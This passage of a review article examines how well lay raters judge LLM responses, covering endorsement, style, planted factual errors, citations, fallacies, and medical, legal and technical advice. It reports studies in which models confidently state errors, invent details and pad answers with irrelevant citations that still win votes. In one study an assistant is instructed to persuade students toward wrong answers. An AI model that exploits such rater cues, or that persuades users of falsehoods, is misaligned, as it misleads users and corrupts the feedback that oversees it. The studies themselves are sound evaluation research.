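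One lay rater's score for endorsement barely predicted another's score for the same response. Even by majority vote, lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 endorsing behaviours that both experts had marked. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 75%.

The contrast with soothing is smaller when sensitivity and specificity are averaged, which gives about 73% for all three kinds of behaviour, where guessing would give 50%. Lay raters marked soothing too freely, seeing it in 41% of the cases where both experts found none, and were much more reluctant to mark endorsing. Their lower sensitivity to endorsing therefore partly reflects a higher threshold for marking it, rather than particular difficulty recognizing it.

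Endorsing was also hard for the experts, whose kappa with each other was only 0.40. The average lay score matched the average expert score about equally well (0.41), although averaging favors the lay raters in this comparison. The reference labels for sensitivity and specificity exclude cases on which the experts disagreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it may also have left easier cases for the lay raters.

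Chi and colleagues also asked lay raters to score how helpful the responses were, from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the default responses, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The difference between friend and therapist was well within the half-point margin the researchers had set beforehand for treating scores as equivalent. Yet across the full set, the LLM judges found more endorsing and less reframing in the friend's responses. For example, the share of responses that stated guesses about motives or outcomes as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist.

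These results show that helpfulness ratings can fail to reflect a difference in endorsing, so training on such ratings could fail to discourage it. They do not show that raters are indifferent to endorsing, because the friend and the therapist also differed in other ways and many of the friend's responses contained no endorsing. A more direct test would compare ratings of two responses that differ only in whether they endorse the user's view.

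Endorsing the user's view is not always a fault. Someone whose employer has withheld wages may need to hear that this was wrong. The lay raters were reading strangers' posts, not seeking help themselves, and the researchers did not measure whether endorsement made anyone feel worse later. Raters can look for endorsement in the text, but whether a response should endorse the user's view depends on facts about the user's situation that raters often cannot see.

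### Literary style

Lay and trained readers can also want different things from the same text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, as well as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, with the author's original for comparison, the one closer to its style. No writer judged their own work.

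In one version, the researchers prompted the models with the same instructions and sample passages they gave the writers. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's books. The percentages for the prompted models are estimates from the published odds ratios.

| Question and type of model | Trained readers choosing AI | Their kappa | General readers choosing AI | Their kappa |
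|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Closer in style, prompted | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Better written, fine-tuned | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

The general readers' low kappas on quality may simply come from differences in taste. The trained readers came from similar programmes, and their classmates or colleagues had probably written some of the human passages, so their higher agreement may also reflect shared conventions.

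Closeness to an author's style is easier to check, because the original was on the page. With prompted models, general readers were evenly split between the AI and human imitations, while trained readers clearly favoured the human ones. But when fine-tuning made the AI imitations much closer, general readers chose them 80% of the time, up from 51%. Their preference for AI on quality rose less, so they were probably not just picking the passage they enjoyed more. As a group, they could recognize a close imitation even though individual readers often disagreed.

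The readers' explanations suggest that lay and trained readers used different criteria. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, an overlapping study with the same trained readers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that lay readers mostly praised flow, organization and ease of reading, while trained readers more often discussed the narrator's voice, characters' inner lives and specific imagery. One lay reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". The complaint is good evidence of how the passage felt to read, but it doesn't show that the imitation was poor, because Wallace was known for very long sentences. Ease of reading could also sway trained readers, one of whom worried in an interview afterwards about having looked mainly for readability.

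Ordinary readers agree about some literary effects. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which compiles published agreement figures, lists an alpha of 0.52 to 0.57 for readers who rated the suspense of sentences in 200 stories, and a kappa of 0.36 for readers judging whether tweets were meant sarcastically. The two measures are not directly comparable, but lower agreement on sarcasm is plausible because readers have to guess what the writer intended, while they can report suspense from their own reaction.

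### Which judgments of style to trust

Ordinary raters can judge reasonably well which of two responses is easier to follow, whether a reply stays on topic and whether it expresses warmth. Even these judgments require several raters per response, because individual ratings are noisy. To find out whether readers understood an explanation, developers should test the readers instead of relying on how clear it seemed.

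Ratings of tone are most informative when the raters resemble the people who will use the system, because trained raters may predict users' feelings worse than other lay people do. Ordinary raters have no such advantage in detecting what a pleasant-sounding response actually does. They often credit dismissive replies with kindness, and they miss many cases in which a supportive reply treats the user's suspicions as fact. People can report their own reactions to a response but are much less reliable at identifying the behaviour that produced them, so the common view that people judge style well is too broad.

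## Can ordinary raters spot false statements?

Ordinary raters miss most false statements when they work quickly and have nothing to check against. The evidence that people judge correctness poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they judge style well. The errors mostly concern everyday matters such as stress, travel or household tasks, which any rater could look up. Raters seldom do, and instead rely on how confident, long or well referenced a response looks. However, some of the best-known evidence comes from crowd workers who also overlooked bad grammar, so it doesn't show that raters are especially bad at spotting false statements.

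### Planted errors

The finding goes back to two studies from 2023. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), first released in 2023, Wu and Aji had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. There were six versions, each written at about 100 words and again at about 50. One version was correct, and three contained one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The other two imitated English learners who made spelling or grammatical mistakes. To a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a supposed combination of flute-playing and yoga.

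Raters saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. The 377 crowd workers, all with strong records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, together judged all 5,280 combinations of question, answer pair and order. Another 20 people, whom the researchers call experts, judged 200 of these comparisons. Each had at least a master's degree and attended two tutorials on the rating criteria, but none specialized in the questions' subjects. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 served as LLM judges.

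The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which every competitor starts at the same level and gains points by winning. The expected score of answer A against answer B, with a tie counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

The crowd's choices gave long correct answers a rating of 1,091 and long answers with major errors a rating of 1,025. That 66-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 59% for the correct answers. The table applies the same conversion to other pairs. Answers are long unless marked as short.

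| What raters judged | Correct answer against... | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Overall quality | Grammatical errors | 61% | 58% | 98% |
| Overall quality | Major factual errors (correct answer is short) | 42% | 69% | 79% |
| Accuracy | Major factual errors | 54% | 78% | 91% |
| Accuracy | Major factual errors (correct answer is short) | 40% | 61% | 89% |
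| Language | Grammatical errors | 56% | 66% | 99% |

GPT-4 was judging its own writing, but Claude-1 also preferred the correct answers to those with major errors, with a win rate of 88%.

Length affected the crowd's ratings more than accuracy did. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, nearly twice as much as adding three major errors, so the crowd rated short correct answers below long answers with major errors. The instructions may have contributed, because level of detail was one of the rating criteria.

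Wu and Aji hoped to solve the problem by having accuracy rated separately from helpfulness and language. GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones for overall quality, but it reversed the order when asked only about accuracy. Separate ratings did not help the crowd, who rated even long answers with major errors as more accurate than short correct ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people rated all three dimensions on one form, whereas GPT-4 answered a separate query for each. When GPT-4 rated all three at once, it too ranked some flawed answers above short correct ones for accuracy.

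A simpler explanation for the crowd's poor performance is that many workers were probably reading carelessly or choosing at random. Even when judging language, they preferred correct answers to ungrammatical ones only 56% of the time. One ungrammatical answer began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly", an error raters can spot without looking anything up. The workers declared a tie in only 9% of comparisons, so reluctance to choose does not explain the result.

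Contrary to the common view, the experts recognized factual errors more reliably than grammatical ones (78% versus 66%). But each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points. The experts' better judgment shows only in the averages, since on individual comparisons their choices agreed with those of the crowd and GPT-4 barely more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.08 and 0.09, respectively).

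### Asking raters to mark errors

Raters might do better if told to look for errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers through Prolific to mark ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition, irrelevance and refusals of reasonable requests. They told these raters to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four LLMs and the rest by people. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important.

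The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

A low weight could mean that people who give overall scores don't notice factual errors or don't mind them. It could also mean that the people marking errors marked the wrong texts, because random mistakes in the marks shrink the estimated weight. Agreement was lowest for factual errors (an AC1 of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals), so marking mistakes were probably common. The people marking errors often had to find a source themselves, unlike most of the raters who had agreed closely about facts in other studies.

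To test whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a response with the same model's response to a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched response lower in more than 97% of pairs, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked mismatched responses as factually wrong more often, although the instructions defined factual errors without reference to the request. This looks like a halo effect, but it did not extend to repetition or bad formatting, perhaps because those faults are easier to see.

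In a further experiment, the models received hidden instructions to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 responses, including some written under instructions about complexity or with no instructions. For comparison, the three researchers marked 300 of the responses themselves. The paper calls these annotations "expert", but the researchers knew what they expected to find. The table shows the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

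| Tone | Crowd workers | The authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious responses, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones, assuming every error they marked was real. Individual workers may have done better, because the researchers combined several workers' marks by majority vote, which would usually discard an error that only one of them noticed.

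The authors' percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. These counts are too small to establish that assertive responses contained more errors, but they make it unlikely that the crowd marked fewer errors in assertive text simply because that text was much more accurate. Tone also affected judgments of repetition. The authors found needless repetition in 10.5% of assertive responses and the crowd in only 1.2%, although spotting it requires only reading the response.

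Newer studies have found similar results. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in step-by-step reasoning and found that a confident tone made people less likely to detect them. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Tone had no clear effect of its own on trust, but people who missed an error trusted the flawed reasoning almost as much as sound reasoning. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

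### Factual errors and one-sided answers

People who use a chatbot see one answer and no form listing error types to look for. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate this by showing each crowd worker a single answer to each of ten questions. In one experiment, 96 workers read answers that were either correct or wrong, with or without a source link they could open. One wrong answer recommended Penedès in Spain, where nobody produces Malbec, to someone who loved hiking and Malbec wine, and linked to a real page about wine tours there.

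Neither the errors nor the bad links significantly affected workers' confidence in the answers or satisfaction with them. The results for perceived correctness are less clear. The paper's discussion reports no significant effect, but its results list a p-value of 0.014 for factual errors, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Any effect was very small and varied between questions, so workers may have caught some errors and missed others.

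In the other experiment, 27 workers read answers on broad or contested subjects such as Richard Nixon's legacy. Some answers covered several viewpoints evenly, and others concentrated on one. Workers rated the one-sided answers as less diverse and less balanced, and were less satisfied with them. They could notice the flaw partly because one-sidedness is visible in the text. Someone who knows little about Nixon can still see that an answer mentioning only his disgrace is incomplete, whereas a reader needs to know about wine to see what is wrong with the Malbec answer. The two experiments used different questions and different flaws, so they cannot show exactly how much harder factual errors are to spot.

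*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) measured the gap in ratings between correct and incorrect responses more directly, in an experiment on ways to display a chatbot's confidence. Participants rated the accuracy of responses about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct responses averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a correct response would get a higher rating than an incorrect one about 55% of the time. That is close to the 54% for the crowd's accuracy ratings in Wu and Aji's study, even though participants in the 2026 experiment also saw information about the chatbot's confidence or sources.

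Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones chatbots make. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) fact-checked 50 randomly chosen conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to LLMs and recorded their preferences. Most of the conversations were about advice, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Typical errors were slightly wrong numbers and invented book titles by real authors, which sound plausible to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

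In two cases, the user chose the response with the most mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how often users chose the more accurate response, so we can't tell how common such choices are. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it invented something. Another dismissed factually correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda, so some users reject true claims as well as accepting false ones.

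Indifference to truth probably doesn't explain these choices. In the PRISM survey of 1,500 people, 49% mentioned truthfulness when asked how an AI model should behave, about twice as many as mentioned any other value.

### Length and citations

Users who vote on their own conversations also favour longer answers and answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,650 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. They estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, and found a coefficient of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual in such analyses, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 58% of votes, other things being equal. The same lead in citations would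 give it about 55%.

The researchers also had an LLM check whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was almost the same for irrelevant citations (0.273) as for citations that supported the claim (0.285). The obvious explanation is that many users don't open the citations they see. However, the data are correlational, and answers with more irrelevant citations may have been better in ways the analysis did not capture.

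Longer answers can also be better, because they often cover more. When users were looking up a single fact, the coefficient for length fell to 0.156, less than half its overall value. This drop is consistent with users rewarding length partly for the extra information.

Researchers who vote on scientific answers seem less easily impressed. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where they compare answers based on the scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141 and a clear preference for citations that support the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons, made by 102 researchers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in source variety raised it by 1.8. In a separate dataset of 169 comparisons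 by PhD-level annotators, answers lost votes when their in-text citations did not match the reference list.

*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for votes on literature reviews. Answers with more citations consistently scored higher, and a large difference in citation count nearly determined the vote. The two results may be compatible, because Hou and colleagues held length, content and variety of sources constant. Answers with more citations are often longer and draw on more sources, so they can win more votes even if voters dislike the extra citations themselves.

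### Labels and faulty reasoning

Most of these studies cannot distinguish people who lack the knowledge to find an error from people who don't try. Logical fallacies help tell the two apart, because a reader can find the flaw without outside facts. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people a short introduction to fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Participants saw the same comments with different labels naming the supposed author, or with no label.

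| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments received an average rating of about 3.84, and the labels did not significantly affect their ratings. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points without a label but only about 0.5 points when the label named a human author. The participants could recognize many of the fallacies, since those who saw no label rated the fallacious comments much lower. People who believed a human was the main author seem to have examined the comments less closely. They finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others, but were just as confident in their ratings.

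Raters who compare two chatbots usually know that both responses come from AI, so this label may not affect their choices. The experiment is also about reasoning, not factual claims. It is still relevant because a cue from outside the text made people overlook flaws they were able to see.

### Why cues replace checking

To catch a false statement, a rater has to notice that it makes a claim, doubt the claim enough to check it, find a good source and compare the claim with the source. For example, one reply begins with the true statement that Earth's orbit is slightly oval, then wrongly attributes the seasons to Earth's distance from the Sun. A rater who has never heard about the tilt of Earth's axis has no reason to doubt the second claim.

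Each of these steps takes time, and paid raters have little. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed up to 30 minutes to check one claim, but Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for marking the errors in two responses. Since median pay was over £13 an hour, a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes on both. The experts in Wu and Aji's study took about two minutes per comparison. Two or three minutes is enough to notice a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day, but not to look up several plausible statistics.

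Tone, length, citation marks and the name of an author take almost no time to notice. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) connects this to psychological research on processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. People are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process, such as those they have heard before or those from someone with a native accent. LLMs write text that is easy to read whether or not it is true, so their false statements feel as true to raters as their accurate ones.

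These cues can affect the rating before any checking begins. A confident, fluent sentence raises no doubt, so the rater doesn't check it. This would explain why confident reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?* led people to miss errors without directly making them more trusting. Raters who verified every claim and raters who noticed nothing suspicious both tick "no error", so the rating form doesn't show who checked.

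People also skip checking LLM output in their own work, so low pay is not the whole explanation. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on LLM output without verifying its accuracy.

### When cues are informative

Raters can reasonably rely on a cue such as tone if it differs between true and false responses. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain a factual error, and 10 of those 20 sound hesitant, compared with 10 of the 80 correct ones. Half of the hesitant responses are then wrong, but only one in eight of the confident ones, so a rater with little time should check the hesitant responses first. If instead a quarter of the wrong responses and a quarter of the correct ones sound hesitant, the error rate is 20% for both hesitant and confident responses, and tone doesn't help the rater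 decide which to check.

Confidence can be a useful cue when speakers know the limits of their knowledge and admit them. It was a poor cue in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, because a single hidden instruction set the tone. Language complexity may have been a useful cue, but the crowd missed it. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of responses written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, while the crowd marked errors in 4.4% and 5.1%. With about 60 responses of each kind, the difference between 18.6% and 25.0% could be due to chance.

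Length is a better guide to completeness than to truth, because each added claim could be wrong. If every claim has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a response with five claims has a 77% chance of being free of errors, and one with ten claims has only a 60% chance.

A citation is most useful to someone who reads the source, as some participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues apparently did. The number of citations is informative only if answers with more of them tend to be more accurate, and a model can easily add irrelevant ones. Labels, likewise, are informative only if they are related to accuracy. In the fallacy experiment, they were uninformative by design, because every comment was written by a human with AI assistance.

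An assistant's past record is harder to fake, if users find out when it was wrong. In experiments on scientific reasoning questions, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who received this feedback adjusted their trust, but not enough. After four errors in a row, an assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time.

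## Can ordinary raters judge code, medical advice and other technical work?

Ordinary raters can often judge technical work if they can try it out and see whether it works. If they can only read it, they often miss serious flaws, and checking carefully may not help because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. Missing knowledge explains only some of the failures, though, because business users in one study also overlooked flaws that they needed only common sense to spot.

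### Business users and data analyses

For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten marketing and sales professionals through Prolific. All had a degree, and none had professional experience in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. An LLM had written and run the code for each analysis, but participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code.

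Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. They earned $8, with a $6 bonus for the best three. The paper mentions no time limit.

Participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Many of the flaws were noticed by only one person, and some that could have led to a bad business decision were noticed by nobody. The table gives four examples.

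| Task | Flaw in the AI's analysis | What a reader needs to notice it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 | Careful reading | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | Basic marketing knowledge | A minority |
| Choose settings that maximize sales | Never went beyond past levels, for example of advertising | Common sense | Nobody |
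| Add variables that help predict sales | Left out useful ones | An idea of what else affects sales | Nobody |

Participants could follow some of the technical material, since 72% of the 79 flaws they identified involved technical content. They also raised false alarms. For example, one participant thought more of the data should go to testing a model than to training it, the reverse of normal practice.

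Presentation hid some problems. One analysis recommended a forecasting model because its mean squared error, about 134 million, was lower than a rival's. The square root, about 11,600, is a typical error in the same units as the sales figures, and a sales manager could have compared it with a normal week's sales. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

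In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 new participants analyses laid out in separate steps. For half of the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each step. Of the 9 people who saw only the steps, 8 noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with 4 of the 9 who also saw alternatives. The groups are too small to be sure of either effect. On four other tasks, participants found more flaws when they saw alternatives, though these flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

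Effort probably mattered too. Some participants showed little interest in the methods and wanted charts and recommendations. A bonus for the top three is also a weak incentive for anyone who doesn't expect to win it.

### Medical answers

Lay readers barely distinguish medical answers that physicians trust from those that physicians doubt. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Their study appeared in 2024 as *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* and in the journal NEJM AI in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

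Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, inaccurate or "maybe" (debatable or heavily dependent on the situation). The researchers classed the 44% of answers with mostly "maybe" or inaccurate marks as low-accuracy. They then had 96 people from Prolific judge ten answers each without knowing who had written them. The pool contained 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

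| Lay judgment | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| I understand the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| The answer is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| I would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Lay raters called 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid, compared with 5% of the other answers, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Their sensitivity (13%) and specificity (95%) average 54%, and guessing would average 50%.

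The physicians' labels are a weak standard. "Low accuracy" includes answers that were only debatable, and the physicians did not always agree. They also knew they were grading an AI, and in a further comparison, physicians rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers only when they knew the source of each answer. Some lay raters may therefore have been right to accept a "low-accuracy" answer.

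The doctors' answers may have done worst because of how they were written. Participants found them the hardest to understand, and one misspelled "circulation" and "if". Length is probably not the reason, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the two groups of AI answers averaged 44 and 40.

Raters need medical knowledge to spot other problems. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated by draining the air around it with a tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". That sounds prudent to a reader who doesn't know what causes the condition.

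GPT-3 is outdated, and newer models make fewer medical errors, but that does not make lay readers better at spotting the errors that remain.

### Legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran a comparable study of legal advice. GPT-4o and three British lawyers answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a Reddit advice forum. The participants lived in the UK and earned £9 an hour. They typically spent about 15 minutes on the session, less than a minute per case, which was too little time to look up the law.

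Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. Fifty people who did not know the source gave the LLM's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. The researchers repeated this with 78 new participants and found a smaller gap, 7.08 to 6.82. Another fifty people, who knew the source, rated the two about equally.

These ratings measure willingness to act, so preferring the LLM's advice is not necessarily a mistake. But readers often could not tell what the advice left out. In one case, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a coloured metal fence. The LLM cited two planning acts and recommended doing as the council said. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special rules apply, as in a conservation area. Participants saw only one answer to each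 question, so those who read the LLM's advice were not told that the owner might not need permission.

Lay readers can also easily miss errors that come from outdated law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law, some involving rules that a recent amendment had changed. The rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied the old rules, while reporting an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10. A lay reader who checks such an answer may find an old web page that confirms it.

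Many people don't check AI legal advice at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users' accounts of such advice, describes users relying heavily on it and doing little to verify it, though the study covers only people who chose to post. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers ask the questions most likely to elicit errors and are the least equipped to notice those errors. For example, a user in *Objection Overruled!* asked about "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", and GPT-4o repeated that name as if it were correct. A lawyer worked out that the user probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984.

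### When searching is not enough

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, measured how far effort could make up for missing knowledge. Specialists wrote four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

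The researchers designed the questions to be hard to look up, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably wider than it would be on typical technical questions. But rushing cannot explain the non-experts' poor results.

Models now score higher than the non-experts. GPT-4 scored 39% in the original study, and by late 2025 the leading models answered more than 90% of a widely used subset correctly. A non-expert's disagreement with a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 90% of such questions correctly and a non-expert 34%, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. They would disagree on about 67% of the questions. The model would be right in 88% of those disagreements and the non-expert in 5%. Even an expert who scored 65% would be right in only 16% of disagreements with the model.

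Raters who mark down every answer that differs from their own would therefore mostly penalize correct answers. They can contribute more by finding evidence that does not require them to solve the problem, such as a failed test. Finding a mistake in a worked solution may also be easier than answering from scratch, but GPQA did not measure that.

### Novices and experts using an assistant

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, observed 13 users of a business software platform as they answered certification questions with the help of its AI assistant. Participants had ten minutes for each of two sets of eight questions. The sets included only questions that one of the researchers had answered correctly with the assistant's help.

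Each participant used the standard assistant for one set and a version adapted to their level of expertise for the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions where participants consulted the assistant.

| Participants | Standard assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 49% | 56% |
| Four intermediate users | 56% | 51% |
| Four experts | 68% | 74% |

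The groups are tiny, and the experts may have known some answers beforehand, so the gap does not measure how well they caught the AI's errors. The researchers still saw that experts were more likely to recognize and ignore invented information. Experts mostly used the assistant to check their own thinking. Novices and intermediate users turned to it when they were unsure, and a novice with no answer in mind has nothing to compare the assistant's answer with.

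Time pressure may also have hurt the novices, because the adapted assistant gave them longer explanations to read during a ten-minute test. When four of the novices later compared answers without a time limit, they found the adapted assistant's answers more helpful 79% of the time.

### Assistants that are always wrong

People who cannot check individual answers might still notice that an assistant is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this with 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics. Participants in the first two experiments were students, who were not rewarded for accuracy and were not allowed to look anything up. They discussed five of the questions with an LLM, for up to five minutes each.

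The LLM had instructions to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student on a question the student was unsure about, and it was correct about half the time. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. Afterwards, they rated how often the LLM had been wrong, from 1 ("rarely") to 7 ("very often").

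| Wrong in the first four conversations | Rated error frequency, no feedback | Rated error frequency, feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, no feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 of 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 of 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 89% | 61% |

Without feedback, students gave the same average error rating to an assistant that had been wrong half the time and one that had been wrong every time. They noticed some difference, since they gave a lower error rating to the assistant that had always been right, but all three were about equally persuasive in the final conversation. The ratings are not percentages, so they don't show exactly how far students underestimated the error rate.

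Existing knowledge gave participants some protection against being misled. Across the experiments, those who were 90% confident in their initial answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to switch to a true answer than to a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was only about one point. However, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to when to resist changing an answer.

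Participants who said they liked thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who had studied physics, logic or probability were not detectably more resistant. In a third experiment, the assistant ended by arguing against an answer that the student had confidently got right. It changed the student's mind 42% of the time in a conversation, but only 17% of the time when it simply stated the wrong answer. The researchers had assigned the answers that these assistants argued for, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

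### What a layperson can test

Users can find out whether a recipe or a program works by trying it, which makes this an experience quality. People also respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with a diagram-drawing AI whose error rate was set at 10%, 30% or 50%. Participants who saw more errors used it less.

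A test can reveal flaws that a layperson would never find by reading. Virk and Liu show code that calls a function that does not exist. A marketing manager would not recognize the mistake, but the program would stop with an error message when run. The analysis that tried only one price, however, runs and produces a plausible number, so the user has to compare the method with the task to find the flaw.

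Code can pass every test a layperson is likely to try and still have security flaws. A login page may accept the right password and reject wrong ones, yet let in an attacker who types specially crafted text. A security specialist knows to try such text, but an ordinary user doesn't, and wouldn't find the flaw by spending another hour on normal passwords.

A dangerous drug interaction is even harder for a layperson to test, and trying the combination could cause the harm. If it harms one patient in 1,000, a patient who takes both drugs and feels fine learns almost nothing. Even if 1,000 patients take both, there is a 37% chance that none will be harmed. One HealthTap user asked whether medical marijuana was safe with two blood-pressure drugs and a pacemaker, which no patient can determine from experience.

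Feedback can also come too late or have too many possible causes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gives the example of job applications, which can fail for many reasons. An applicant who follows a chatbot's advice and gets rejected doesn't know whether the advice was bad.

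## On which dimensions do experts agree?

Experts agree most closely about whether a response contains something specific, such as an apology or a required fact. They agree much less about whether it warns of enough risks or suits a person in distress. Many studies that find ordinary raters unreliable compare them with experts, whose verdicts are a weaker reference on the dimensions where experts often disagree. For example, two counselling experts who judged whether replies endorsed a user's view had a kappa of only 0.40, so a lay rater who contradicts one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

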